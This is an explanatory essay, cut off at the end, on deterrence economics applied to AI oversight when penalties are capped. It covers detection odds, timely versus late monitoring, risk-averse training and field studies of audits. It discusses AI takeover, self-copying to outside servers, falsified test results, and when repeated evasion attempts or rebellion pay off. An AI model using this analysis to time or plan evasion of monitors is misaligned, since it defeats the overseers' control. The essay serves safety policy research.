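# Detection as the Remaining Means of Deterrence When Penalties Are Capped

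## Why does a limit on penalties leave only detection?

Deterrence occurs when someone chooses not to break a rule because the penalty they expect outweighs the benefit. Prevention, by contrast, blocks the act whatever the person expects. The economic theory of deterrence treats the decision to offend as an ordinary weighing of benefits against costs. It goes back to eighteenth-century writers such as Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. According to Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), economists then did almost no work on it until the late 1960s.

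In the theory, an authority can adjust the chance of catching an offender and the size of the penalty. For some actors, the penalty cannot rise past a certain point. The textbook case is a person without savings, from whom a court cannot collect a fine. AI systems that act on their own may be an extreme case, because they own nothing and one that overpowered its overseers would escape punishment entirely.

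### Becker's model

The modern theory starts with the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when it promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits.

Write *g* for the gain from the forbidden act, *p* for the probability that the authorities catch and penalise the actor, and *S* for the size of the penalty. In Becker's version the offender keeps the gain either way and pays *S* only if caught. An actor who cares about averages and not about risk therefore offends when

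*g* > *pS*.

The product *pS* is the expected sanction. Suppose the fine is $500 and the chance of paying it is 20 percent, so that the expected sanction is $100. Someone who stands to gain $150 offends. If the chance rises to 40 percent, the expected sanction becomes $200 and the act no longer pays. Doubling the fine to $1,000 and leaving the chance at 20 percent has exactly the same effect. (The fines and probabilities are from Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*.)

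Raising the penalty and raising *p* by the same proportion deter equally only if a person is indifferent to risk. People who dislike risk would rather face a larger chance of a small fine than a smaller chance of a large one with the same average, so raising the penalty deters them more. Yet Becker noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and crime data from American states pointed the same way. He inferred that offenders must like risk. Shavell later suggested a simpler explanation, that large penalties may deter little because people cannot pay them.

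A government can deter crime by raising either *p* or *S*. Becker compared the two by adding up society's losses from crime: the harm from offences net of the offenders' gains, the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of carrying out punishments. If the government halves *p* and doubles *S*, the expected sanction stays the same, so risk-neutral offenders commit as many offences as before and do the same harm. The total burden of punishment is also unchanged, since half as many people each bear twice as much. But spending on police and courts falls. The government can keep repeating this step, so the policy with the smallest total loss pushes *p* towards zero and *S* as high as possible. Becker thought this helped to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a small chance of capture.

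Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, explained that if fines had no limit, a government could deter everyone at negligible cost by combining a tiny chance of detection with a correspondingly enormous fine. Kaplow called that case unrealistic, and there are several reasons to stop short of it even when a larger fine is available. Becker pointed out that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Kaplow argued that if people who offend anyway dislike risk, a rare and ruinous fine makes them worse off by more than the money, so it can be worth paying for more detection to keep the fine moderate.

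Those are reasons for choosing a smaller penalty, whereas a ceiling makes a larger one impossible. Shavell gives a case in which each person has $10,000. A fine of $1,000 at a 10 percent chance of detection yields an expected sanction of $100. So does $2,000 at 5 percent, and so does $10,000 at 1 percent, with less spent on enforcement each time. The fine cannot rise further because it already takes everything the person has, so if the chance drops to half a percent, the expected sanction falls to $50. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with $5,000 would gain $100 from the act. At a 1 percent chance of detection, even a fine of the full $5,000 produces an expected sanction of only $50, so no fine will deter the act unless the chance of detection rises above 2 percent.

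Becker's article did not formally treat such limits. Polinsky and Shavell credit that step to work published in 1979, some of it their own. In their survey, the best fine for risk-neutral offenders is their entire wealth, because a smaller fine would require more spending on detection to deter the same offences. Once the fine is at that level, the only remaining decision is how much to spend on catching people. They also show that a government weighing costs would stop before deterring every harmful act, because the last offences it could deter do little net harm and detection still costs money. The more harm each offence does, the more it is worth spending on detection.

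Human law can partly overcome the limit on penalties because it can punish in more than one way. Becker argued that when the harm exceeds what an offender owns, courts have to supplement fines with prison or a similar punishment. This raises the maximum penalty considerably, but a limit remains because an offender cannot serve more than a lifetime in prison.

### The judgment-proof injurer

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if their assets are too small to cover the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such people behave, using accidents rather than crimes. An injurer can take more care, at a cost, to make an accident less likely. An accident causes a fixed loss, and the injurer owes all of it but can pay only up to the value of their assets, *y*. The socially best level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss. The injurer instead minimizes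 the cost of care plus the chance of an accident times *y*. In Shavell's illustration, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

Suppose an accident would cause a loss of $100,000 and has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a $5,000 precaution would cut the chance to 2 percent (the probabilities and the precaution's cost are invented). The precaution reduces expected losses by $8,000, which is more than it costs, so the injurer ought to take it. But an injurer with only $30,000 in assets would save just 8 percent of $30,000, or $2,400, and so does not take it. Shavell proved that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all. Limited assets also affect which activities people undertake. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can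 lose no more than its $100 million.

In this model, everyone knows who caused the accident and the court always holds that party liable, yet the incentive still falls short. Improving detection after the harm would therefore change nothing.

What does help is looking at conduct. The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which the injurer owes the loss however careful they were. Under a negligence rule an injurer who took proper care owes nothing, so the precaution wipes out the whole expected payment and not just part of it. With the same invented figures:

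| Injurer's assets | Saved by taking care, strict liability | Saved by taking care, negligence rule | Takes the $5,000 precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $2,400 | $3,000 | Under neither rule |
| $60,000 | $4,800 | $6,000 | Only under negligence |
| $100,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | Under both |

The injurer in the middle row takes the precaution despite having assets far below the possible loss, but only because the court can tell whether they took it. Shavell's 2003 chapters contain a similar result for penalties on risky acts themselves. If an act has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm, an authority that fines offenders only when harm occurs must charge $1,000, which the offender must be able to pay. An authority that catches and fines every such act, harmful or not, can charge $100 each time, so the offender needs only $100.

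Most of the remedies that Shavell considered in 1986 require someone to be able to observe or control what the injurer does. Compulsory insurance leads injurers to take proper care if insurers can observe how careful they are and set premiums to match. If insurers cannot, full coverage removes the last reason to be careful. Making a third party liable, such as an employer or a parent company, works to the extent that this party has assets and can control the injurer's behavior. For an AI system, the obvious third party is the developer, which has money to lose. A penalty on the developer gives it a reason to watch the system, but gives the system itself no reason to refrain from causing harm.

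### Two ceilings for AI systems

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists sanctions that a legal system might impose directly on AI agents: disabling or deregistering them, barring them from certain activities, confiscating their assets, modifying them, and destroying them. Confiscation cannot punish a system that owns nothing. That leaves shutdown, deletion, retraining and loss of access. None of these can increase with the severity of the offence, so deletion is the same penalty for a small fraud as for a catastrophe.

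The usable penalty may be even smaller than this list suggests. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers a company that owns a capable AI system whose goals differ from the company's. The company has good reason to switch the system off or reprogram it even if it has done nothing wrong, and the law allows this. A penalty deters only by making the offender worse off than it would otherwise have been, so a system that already expects to be shut down has nothing further to lose by offending. The paper models this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000; if both do, each gets 1,000; if only one does, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and threatening the AI with punishment doesn't change this because the AI expects the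 same treatment anyway.

How tightly penalties are limited depends on what a system expects to gain from behaving well. If good conduct would let it keep operating, even for a limited time, then it would lose that by being shut down, and *S* is small but not zero. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. They also think the limit can be raised. Their main proposal is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that peaceful trade becomes worth more to them than conflict. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) applies this to deterrence, since a sanction can take property from AIs that own it. It suggests requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance, on the model of the *peculium*, a fund that an owner could grant to a slave for business ventures. Such a fund would raise *S* only to the size of the fund.

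It would also work only if the prospect of losing the money changed the system's behaviour. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value wealth or freedom, and that designing them to value freedom could give them a reason to resist being shut down. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) says that most systems now in use have no lasting preferences about their own fate, so experiments are needed to find out whether penalties affect them. What a system "expects" or "has to lose" is shorthand for how its behaviour changes with the consequences it predicts.

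The other ceiling is that someone has to impose the penalty, and after a successful seizure of power nobody could. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about a peace treaty. If humans and AIs signed a contract not to destroy each other and one side broke it, there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue". Enforcement could become difficult well before any takeover because, as Kolt notes, it may become impossible in practice to disable or destroy agents more capable than humans.

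When an AI system has little to lose, *S* is small, but the penalty can still be imposed weeks after the offence. For example, a developer can retrain a system after discovering that it has been falsifying test results. A completed seizure of power makes *S* zero, even if there is a perfect record of how it happened, so detecting it afterwards has no deterrent effect. Only detection early enough to stop the seizure and deny the gain could give the system a reason not to try.

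### What is left to adjust

With *S* at its ceiling, overseers can raise the expected sanction only by raising *p*. In Becker's argument, a government could lower *p* as far as it liked and compensate by raising *S* without limit. Raising *p* to compensate for a capped *S* is more limited, because *p* cannot exceed 1. A gain larger than *S* will therefore outweigh even a certain penalty if the actor keeps the gain.

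Three kinds of oversight affect *p*. Monitoring means checking a system's actions as it takes them, or soon enough afterwards to intervene. Auditing means examining records or past behaviour later, usually in more depth and often only from a sample. AI control is oversight meant to keep an AI system's actions safe even if its aims are bad. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay that favours a different approach, associates AI control with the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris and says it focuses on stopping such systems from subverting safety measures or escaping. Much of AI control is prevention. A barrier that holds protects people even if the system never considered its odds of failure, but it deters the system only if the system weighs those odds before acting.

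## How much more detection makes up for a smaller penalty?

The amount of extra detection needed depends on how much of the gain the actor keeps when caught. A fraudster caught a year later may already have spent the money, while one whose bank freezes the transfer gets nothing. Deterring the first takes more detection than deterring the second, and the difference grows as the penalty shrinks.

Suppose for now that the actor is indifferent to risk, knows the chance of detection, and refrains if it expects no net gain.

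### When the actor keeps the gain

Becker's model describes late detection: the act is worth *g* − *pS*, so deterrence needs

*p* ≥ *g*/*S*.

Halving the penalty doubles the detection required to keep the expected penalty the same. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, the ceiling comes from public opinion rather than poverty. Suppose a city wants drivers to face an expected fine of $10 for double parking. If it could fine a driver their entire wealth of $10,000, it would need to catch about one offence in a thousand. If people regard any fine above $100 as unfair, it needs to catch one in ten.

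More detection can make up for a smaller penalty only until *S* falls to *g*, when the overseer must catch every offence. If *S* is smaller than *g*, no amount of late detection is enough.

Polinsky and Shavell add that a low cap on penalties can even be a reason to spend less on detection, because catching one more offender then deters little. Each extra percentage point of late detection lowers the value of the act by only 1 percent of *S*.

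### When detection takes the gain away

Now suppose the overseer stops the act before it pays off. The actor gets *g* only if it escapes detection, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise pays *S*. The act is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pS*, so deterrence needs

*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *S*), which is the same as *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ *g*/*S*.

*p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of detection, so a 75 percent chance is odds of 3 to 1. The odds must be at least as large as the ratio of the gain to the penalty, so halving the penalty doubles the odds required. Odds have no upper limit, so as long as *S* is above zero, some chance of timely detection below 100 percent is enough to deter for any given gain.

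| Penalty relative to gain (*S*/*g*) | Late detection needed | Detection in time needed | Odds of detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | impossible | 0.67 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.1 | impossible | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.01 | impossible | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

Raising detection from 0.91 to 0.99 means cutting missed attempts from about 9 in 100 to 1 in 100. When the penalty is small, the overseer can miss at most a share of roughly *S*/*g* of attempts and still deter them. Each tenfold cut in the penalty therefore requires a tenfold cut in misses, and a penalty one-thousandth the size of the gain would require 99.9 percent detection.

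However, each percentage point of timely detection deters more than a point of late detection, because it lowers the value of the act by 1 percent of *g* + *S* rather than 1 percent of *S*. If the penalty is a tenth of the gain, the effect is eleven times as large. Polinsky and Shavell's reason for spending less on detection under a low ceiling is therefore much weaker if the overseer can act in time. Some models of inspection assume that the overseer can do so. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026), an inspector who detects an infraction also halts it.

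An overseer that detects an offense late may still be able to take back the gain. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, assume that a caught offender loses a share *a* of the gain, which makes the act worth *g* − *pag* − *pS*. Setting *a* to 0 gives the formula for late detection, and setting it to 1 gives the formula for detection in time. Deterrence requires *p* ≥ *g*/(*ag* + *S*), which is possible only if the recovered gain plus the penalty is at least as large as the original gain. If the penalty is worth a tenth of the gain, an overseer that recovers half of the gain deters nobody, even if it catches every offender. An overseer that recovers 95 percent of the gain must catch about 95 percent of offenders to deter them.

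An overseer can recover less of a gain when the offender can use it quickly. Mungan and Klick predict that extra police deter theft of cash less than theft of goods the thief has to sell, because selling takes time. An AI system's gains could differ in the same way. If a system obtains computing power without permission, its developer can cut off whatever the system has not yet used. If the system copies itself to a server outside the developer's reach, the developer may recover nothing by discovering the copy later.

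### When only some of the detection is in time

Most oversight mixes the two. Let *d* be the chance that the overseer catches an attempt in time and *l* the chance that it catches it late. The actor keeps the gain unless detection comes in time, and pays the penalty in either case, so the act is worth (1 − *d*)*g* − (*d* + *l*)*S*. Deterrence needs

(*d* + *l*)*S* ≥ (1 − *d*)*g*.

Late penalties are impossible after a seizure of power, so *l* drops out and the condition becomes *dS* ≥ (1 − *d*)*g*. This is the odds rule applied only to timely detection.

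Take an overseer who eventually catches 95 percent of attempts. The largest gain it can deter depends heavily on how many of those catches come in time:

| Caught in time | Caught late | Largest gain deterred if late penalties are possible | Largest gain deterred if success ends the power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 19*S* | 19*S* |
| 90% | 5% | 9.5*S* | 9*S* |
| 47.5% | 47.5% | 1.8*S* | 0.9*S* |
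| 0% | 95% | 0.95*S* | none |

If 5 of the 95 percentage points of detection come late instead of in time, the largest gain that the overseer can deter halves. If half of all detection comes late, that gain falls from 19*S* to 1.8*S*, or to about 0.9*S* if success puts the actor beyond punishment. A total detection rate is therefore a poor measure of deterrence unless it is reported with the time of each detection.

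An audit adds to *l* if it uncovers a completed act, and to *d* if it finds preparations, such as credentials stored for later use, while the overseer can still intervene. Only audits that find preparations deter a seizure of power.

### Why certainty can matter more than severity

Mungan and Klick's 2014 article shows why certainty of punishment could deter more than severity even if Becker was wrong to infer that offenders like risk. If offenders lose their gains when caught, a higher chance of detection makes them more likely both to be punished and to lose those gains, whereas a larger penalty only makes the punishment more severe.

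Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals’ Risk Preferences*, use a fine of $500 and a 50 percent chance of having to pay it. Raising the chance to 60 percent or the fine to $600 is a 20 percent increase, and either change raises the expected fine from $250 to $300. Suppose the offender gains $250 and keeps it even if caught, so the act initially breaks even (the gains in this example are invented). Either change then makes the act lose $50 on average. If the offender forfeits the gain when caught, the break-even gain is $500. Raising the fine still makes the act lose $50 on average, but raising the chance of detection makes it lose $100.

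With complete forfeiture, a 1 percent rise in *p* lowers the value of the act 1 + *g*/*S* times as much as a 1 percent rise in *S*. This ratio is 1.5 if the penalty is twice the gain and 11 if the penalty is a tenth of the gain. A percentage increase in certainty therefore deters risk-neutral people more than the same percentage increase in severity. The same is true of people who mildly dislike risk, though the difference is smaller, so a stronger response to certainty does not prove that offenders enjoy gambling.

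Forfeiture can also be a matter of delay. Mungan and Klick describe a thief who buries $100 and, if caught, has to wait out a 25-year sentence before spending it. If the thief values money 10 percent less for each year of waiting and has a 25 percent chance of going to prison, the expected value of the loot is $77.31. Doubling the chance of prison reduces it to $54.62. Doubling the sentence to 50 years reduces it only to $75.21, because money 25 years away is already worth so little. (These figures count only the delay and leave out the unpleasantness of prison.)

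Catching offenders in the act has the same effect as forfeiture only if more policing also makes crimes fail more often. Mungan and Klick consider a case where some attempts fail and the police can punish failed attempts as well as completed crimes. If more policing raises the chance of punishment but leaves the chance of success unchanged, risk-neutral offenders respond equally to certainty and severity. They respond more to certainty only if more policing also lowers the chance of success. Mungan and Klick think it usually does, because the patrols that lead to arrests also interrupt crimes, and because offenders who face tighter enforcement have to prepare for longer, which exposes them for longer. An alarm that nobody answers until an AI system has finished acting would fail this condition, because it raises the chance of a penalty without reducing the gain.

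Mungan and Klick conclude that small penalties for failed attempts could be enough, because the offender has already lost the gain, and that large penalties may be best kept for completed crimes whose proceeds the authorities cannot recover. An overseer whose penalties are capped cannot impose larger ones for the acts it fails to stop, so it has to stop more of them.

Reputation can give certainty a further advantage. In the model in *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions* (Fluet and Mungan, 2020), people deal less favorably with a convicted offender than with someone who has a clean record. Suppose 20 people in 100 offend. If the police catch a tenth of them, 98 people have clean records and 18 of those are offenders. If the police catch nine-tenths, 82 people have clean records and only 2 are offenders. Better detection therefore makes a clean record more valuable, so an offender loses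 more by being caught even though the formal penalty is the same. For an AI system, this would raise *S* only if a good record gave the system something it would act to keep, such as continued access to tools.

### When the penalty is close to zero

When the penalty *S* is 0, no detection rate below 100 percent satisfies the odds rule. The expected value of the act is (1 − *p*)*g*, which is positive whenever there is any chance of success, so even at 99 percent detection an attempt offers a possible gain with no possible loss.

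An actor that loses nothing when caught can also keep trying. If an overseer stops each attempt with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63 percent. To hold that chance to 1 percent, the overseer would have to stop each attempt with a probability of about 0.9999. The true chance of a success could be lower than this calculation suggests, because an overseer who learns from each failed attempt will find the next one easier to catch, or higher, because the actor may learn from it too.

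A real penalty for every failed attempt removes much of this problem. An actor that the overseer catches 99 percent of the time will, on average, fail 99 times before its first success. In general, the average number of failures is *p*/(1 − *p*), exactly the odds in the odds rule. If each failure brings a penalty *S*, an actor that persists until it succeeds faces an average total penalty of 99*S*. It therefore refrains if 99*S* is at least *g*, the same threshold as for a single attempt. Anything else the actor loses by trying also helps. Even with no penalty, 99 percent detection deters an actor if each attempt uses up time or resources worth more than 1 percent of the gain.

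Another remedy is for the overseer to shut the actor out the first time it catches the actor, which lowers the chance that the actor ever succeeds from 63 percent to 1 percent. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation. The sanction reduces harm, even if nobody fears it, by removing someone from a position in which they could do harm, as when a driver loses a licence or a business loses the right to operate.

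Exclusion is also a penalty if the actor loses something by it. Let *V* be the value the actor expects from keeping its position, and suppose it keeps its position if the act goes undetected. Then *V* replaces *S*, and deterrence requires the odds of detection to be at least *g*/*V*. An actor that values its ordinary work has a lasting reason to refrain, but one that values only later chances at the same forbidden gain has a reason to wait for the best of them. Such an actor would pass up a 1 percent chance of success today for a 10 percent chance next year, and its good behavior in the meantime would not be evidence that deterrence will last.

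Incapacitation can also undercut deterrence. As Polinsky and Shavell note, its logic might justify imprisoning a dangerous person who has committed no crime. An overseer who shuts down AI systems whenever they seem dangerous, regardless of what they have done, may prevent harm, but leaves a system with nothing further to lose, which is the problem Salib and Goldstein identified.

The odds rule itself shows deterrence shading into prevention. With a penalty twice the gain, timely detection of one attempt in three is enough to deter. If the actor tried anyway, two-thirds of its attempts would succeed, so most of the protection comes from the actor's decision to refrain. With a penalty worth 1 percent of the gain, the necessary detection rate is 99 percent, and a monitor that good would stop 99 attempts in 100 whether or not it deterred anyone. In general, the share of the protection that depends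 on the actor refraining is *S*/(*g* + *S*), which shrinks towards zero with the penalty. (That share is for a single attempt. Deterrence is worth more if the actor could otherwise make many.)

Deterrence depends on what the actor believes, whereas blocking an attempt does not. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people respond to the chance of detection they perceive, that this perception may take a year or more to catch up with a real change, and that people may be unable to tell very small probabilities apart. If someone treats every chance below 1 percent as 1 percent, raising the true chance from half a percent to 1 percent adds no deterrence. Something similar could happen near certainty, where an actor that cannot tell 99 percent from 99.9 percent will not respond to the improvement that a tenfold smaller penalty requires, although the better monitor will still block more attempts.

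### What changes if the actor dislikes risk

For an actor that cares about risk, the odds of timely detection have to match the ratio between how much the actor values gaining *g* and how much it minds losing *S*. An actor that dislikes risk gives less weight to a large gain and more to a loss, so deterring it requires less detection, while deterring an actor that likes risk requires more.

The effect can be very large. Economists often describe risk aversion with the function *u*(*x*) = −e^(−*αx*), where *x* is the actor's wealth and a larger *α* means more aversion. This is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, set *α* at 0.01 per dollar, which makes a coin flip for $100 worth about $38 to the actor instead of $50. With a penalty of $10, the odds rule then gives:

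| Gain | Timely detection needed, indifferent to risk | Timely detection needed, CARA with *α* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| $1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| $1,000,000 | 99.999% | 90.5% |

The right-hand column stops rising because the function has an upper limit. Once the actor has gained several hundred dollars, more money adds almost nothing, so a million dollars is hardly more tempting than a thousand.

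Risk aversion can deter an actor only if the act could leave the actor worse off than refraining. If detection comes after the actor has secured the gain, and the gain exceeds the penalty, the actor comes out ahead even when punishment is certain. An actor who can retry freely and faces no penalty also has nothing to lose.

Several writers propose giving AI systems something to lose by paying them for cooperation, with the payment forfeited if they rebel. The property that Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own would have a similar effect. Dhoot and colleagues explain that payment works poorly on a misaligned system that is risk-neutral, because such a system maximizes its expected resources and developers could not afford to outbid what it might gain by rebelling. Suppose a system must choose between a certain $300 and an attempt to gain $1 million that yields nothing if it fails. A risk-neutral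 system takes the $300 only if the overseer would stop at least 99.97 percent of attempts. For the CARA system, $300 is already worth about 95 percent as much as any sum could be, so it takes the $300 even if the overseer would stop only about 5 percent of attempts.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, an essay by Thornley and MacAskill, recommends aiming for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and gives a rule of thumb that fits this arithmetic. Misaligned but risk-averse AIs would cooperate roughly when they think they are more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. They must therefore trust the promise of payment, and rebellion must have a real chance of failing. Forethought's newsletter acknowledges that the second condition will not hold for AIs that could rebel with near-certain success. One reader objected there that the plan might remove early warnings, since AIs would rebel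 only once nobody could stop them. The reply was that an AI could provide similar warning, without the damage, by accepting payment for compelling evidence that it or other AIs are misaligned.

It is uncertain whether developers can produce such systems. Dhoot and colleagues wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as though the description were always in their instructions. Two Gemma models came close to matching their behavior with the description present, while two Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the format of the decisions, the best Qwen versions chose the intended option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained directly on benchmark questions. Direct training did as well or better on the Gemma models. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on every question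 near the intended threshold. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could weaken deterrence by making a delayed penalty count for less.

A harder problem is that developers can feasibly train risk aversion only on low-stakes gambles (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*). A chance to seize power would be very different from those gambles. Dhoot and colleagues summarize that paper's evidence as showing partial generalization from low stakes to much larger payoffs.

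Without such training, many recent models choose much as the risk-neutral formulas assume. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the coin flip at about 7.6 tokens, well below its average of 10, whereas GPT-5.6 chose as a risk-neutral player would. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 much more so, with very high rates of refusal. Four leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, they valued the gambles at 8 to 24 percent below their average payoff. The CARA system in the table is far more cautious, valuing a coin flip for $1 million at about $69.

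The researchers warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what models do when they act as agents. They also tested only bets with even odds, whereas a closely monitored system would face a small chance of a large gain.

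## What happened when detection of human offences rose and penalties stayed small?

In field studies where authorities checked people or firms more often or more accurately without changing the penalties, offending usually fell, but the amount of extra checking poorly predicted how much. In Indonesia, a 25-fold rise in the chance of an audit cut missing money by about 30 percent. In Denmark, a 12 percent rise in the chance of detection cut reoffending by about 32 percent.

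The penalties in these studies were fixed but not always small. Danish burglars faced prison, whereas Indonesian village officials rarely faced prosecution.

### A DNA register in Denmark

In May 2005, Denmark let police register the DNA of anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. Until then, they could register only people suspected of the most serious crimes, such as murder and rape, and only if an investigation needed the sample. The share of charged men added to the register rose from 4 percent in May to almost 40 percent in October.

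*The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compared men aged 18 to 30 whom police charged before the change with those charged after it, using 66,911 charges against 38,674 men. Registration in the DNA database cut the chance of a conviction for a new crime within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent.

Convictions are hard to use as a measure of deterrence here, because a better register also helps police solve more of the crimes that people commit. To separate the two effects, Anker and colleagues looked at charges brought within three weeks of the crime. A laboratory takes about four weeks to process a sample from a crime scene, so a DNA match cannot explain these charges, and a fall in them has to come from men committing fewer crimes.

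Without registration, the men would have committed about 1.63 crimes each over three years, and police solved about 40 percent of such crimes. Registration led police to solve another 0.077 crimes per man, which raised the chance of detection by about 12 percent. It also led each man to commit about 0.52 fewer crimes, a fall of 32 percent. Dividing 32 by 12 gives the paper's main estimate, which is that a 1 percent rise in the chance of detection reduces crime by about 2.7 percent.

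That number holds only if registration deters quickly solved and slowly solved crimes equally. If the two effects differed by 20 percent, the estimate would be 2.4 or 2.9. The effect on the chance of any new conviction was smaller after three years, at 4.7 points, and only marginally significant. Men aged 18 to 23 accounted for most of the response, and Anker and colleagues warn against applying the results to the whole population.

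A DNA match comes weeks after the crime, so the study mostly concerns late detection, which can deter only if the penalty exceeds the gain. A prison sentence probably outweighs what most burglars take. The study is therefore good evidence that people respond to the probability of detection (*p*) when the penalty (*S*) is substantial, but weaker evidence that they do when it is small.

### Certain audits, uncertain penalties

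An inspection harms an offender only if it takes place, exposes the offence, and leads to a penalty. In Becker's model, *p* is the product of the chances of those three events. In a hypothetical case where an inspection is certain, one inspection in four exposes the offence, and one exposure in five leads to a penalty, *p* is 5 percent.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment that raised only the chance of an audit. It covered 608 villages in Java that were about to build roads with government money. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. After the villages had won their grants but before construction began, 283 randomly chosen villages learned that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their projects. The rest kept the usual chance of about 4 percent.

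To measure theft, engineers dug sample holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken built four short test roads to see how much material disappears without any theft, then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with the village's reported spending.

In villages without the audit threat, 27.7 percent of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. Olken's overall estimate is a fall of about 8 percentage points. The difference shrinks to 4.8 points under one adjustment and is not statistically significant, but the estimates vary less, at about 9 points, when they include smaller structures such as culverts and retaining walls.

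The engineers finished measuring before the final audits. Villages that had also been audited during construction did no better than villages that had only received the warning. The fall therefore seems to have come from deterrence rather than from auditors correcting problems.

Still, almost a fifth of the money went missing in villages that were certain to face an audit. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but the problems were usually procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, 38 percent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17 percent lacked receipts. Such findings are embarrassing but do not prove theft. Even when auditors could show that an official had stolen, the usual consequence was having to return the money publicly.

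The effect of audits also depended on what officials had to lose. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so a village head could lose the next election because of them. Where the head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimated that the audit threat cut missing spending to about 6 percent. Olken did not assign election dates at random, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the model, in which raising *p* has a larger effect when *S* is larger.

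Officials seem to have found another way to profit. The auditors did not check who worked on the roads, and in audited villages relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on them. On average, 30 percent of all households got such work. Olken could not rule out a more innocent explanation, such as officials hiring relatives they trusted to do good work.

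In a separate part of the experiment, Olken encouraged villagers to watch the officials. Sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40 percent, but overall theft barely changed. The invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points and had no effect on missing materials. Workers apparently came to defend their own pay, while nobody had much personal reason to check the gravel deliveries.

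A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat found an even weaker response to extra checks. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the state's pollution regulator to inspect a random group of industrial plants more often. Those plants became twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules, but no more likely to be penalised, and their compliance improved only slightly.

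Duflo and colleagues argue that the extra inspections did little because they went to plants at random, not because the regulator never punished anyone. The regulator often penalised extreme violators, and it followed up the extra inspections in the same way as its ordinary ones. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. In their model, an inspection that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. That estimate comes from fitting a model to the trial, so it is less secure than the trial's finding that extra random inspections did little.

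Random inspections sometimes have a stronger effect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper on workplace safety in the United States, found that random inspections reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9 percent over the next five years. Using a model, it estimated that better targeting could prevent 66 percent more injuries at the inspected workplaces without extra cost. Some of the benefit of inspections may come from prevention rather than deterrence, since an inspector can get an employer to repair a dangerous machine even if the employer doesn't fear a fine.

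Better evidence can help more than additional visits. *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, by Duflo and the same co-authors, describes another trial in Gujarat. Plants there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, which encouraged the auditors to understate pollution. Independent auditors reported more accurately, and plants responded by polluting less.

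### When checking is automatic

When employers report wages, tax authorities can learn what workers earned without visiting them. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how much difference this reporting makes, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest.

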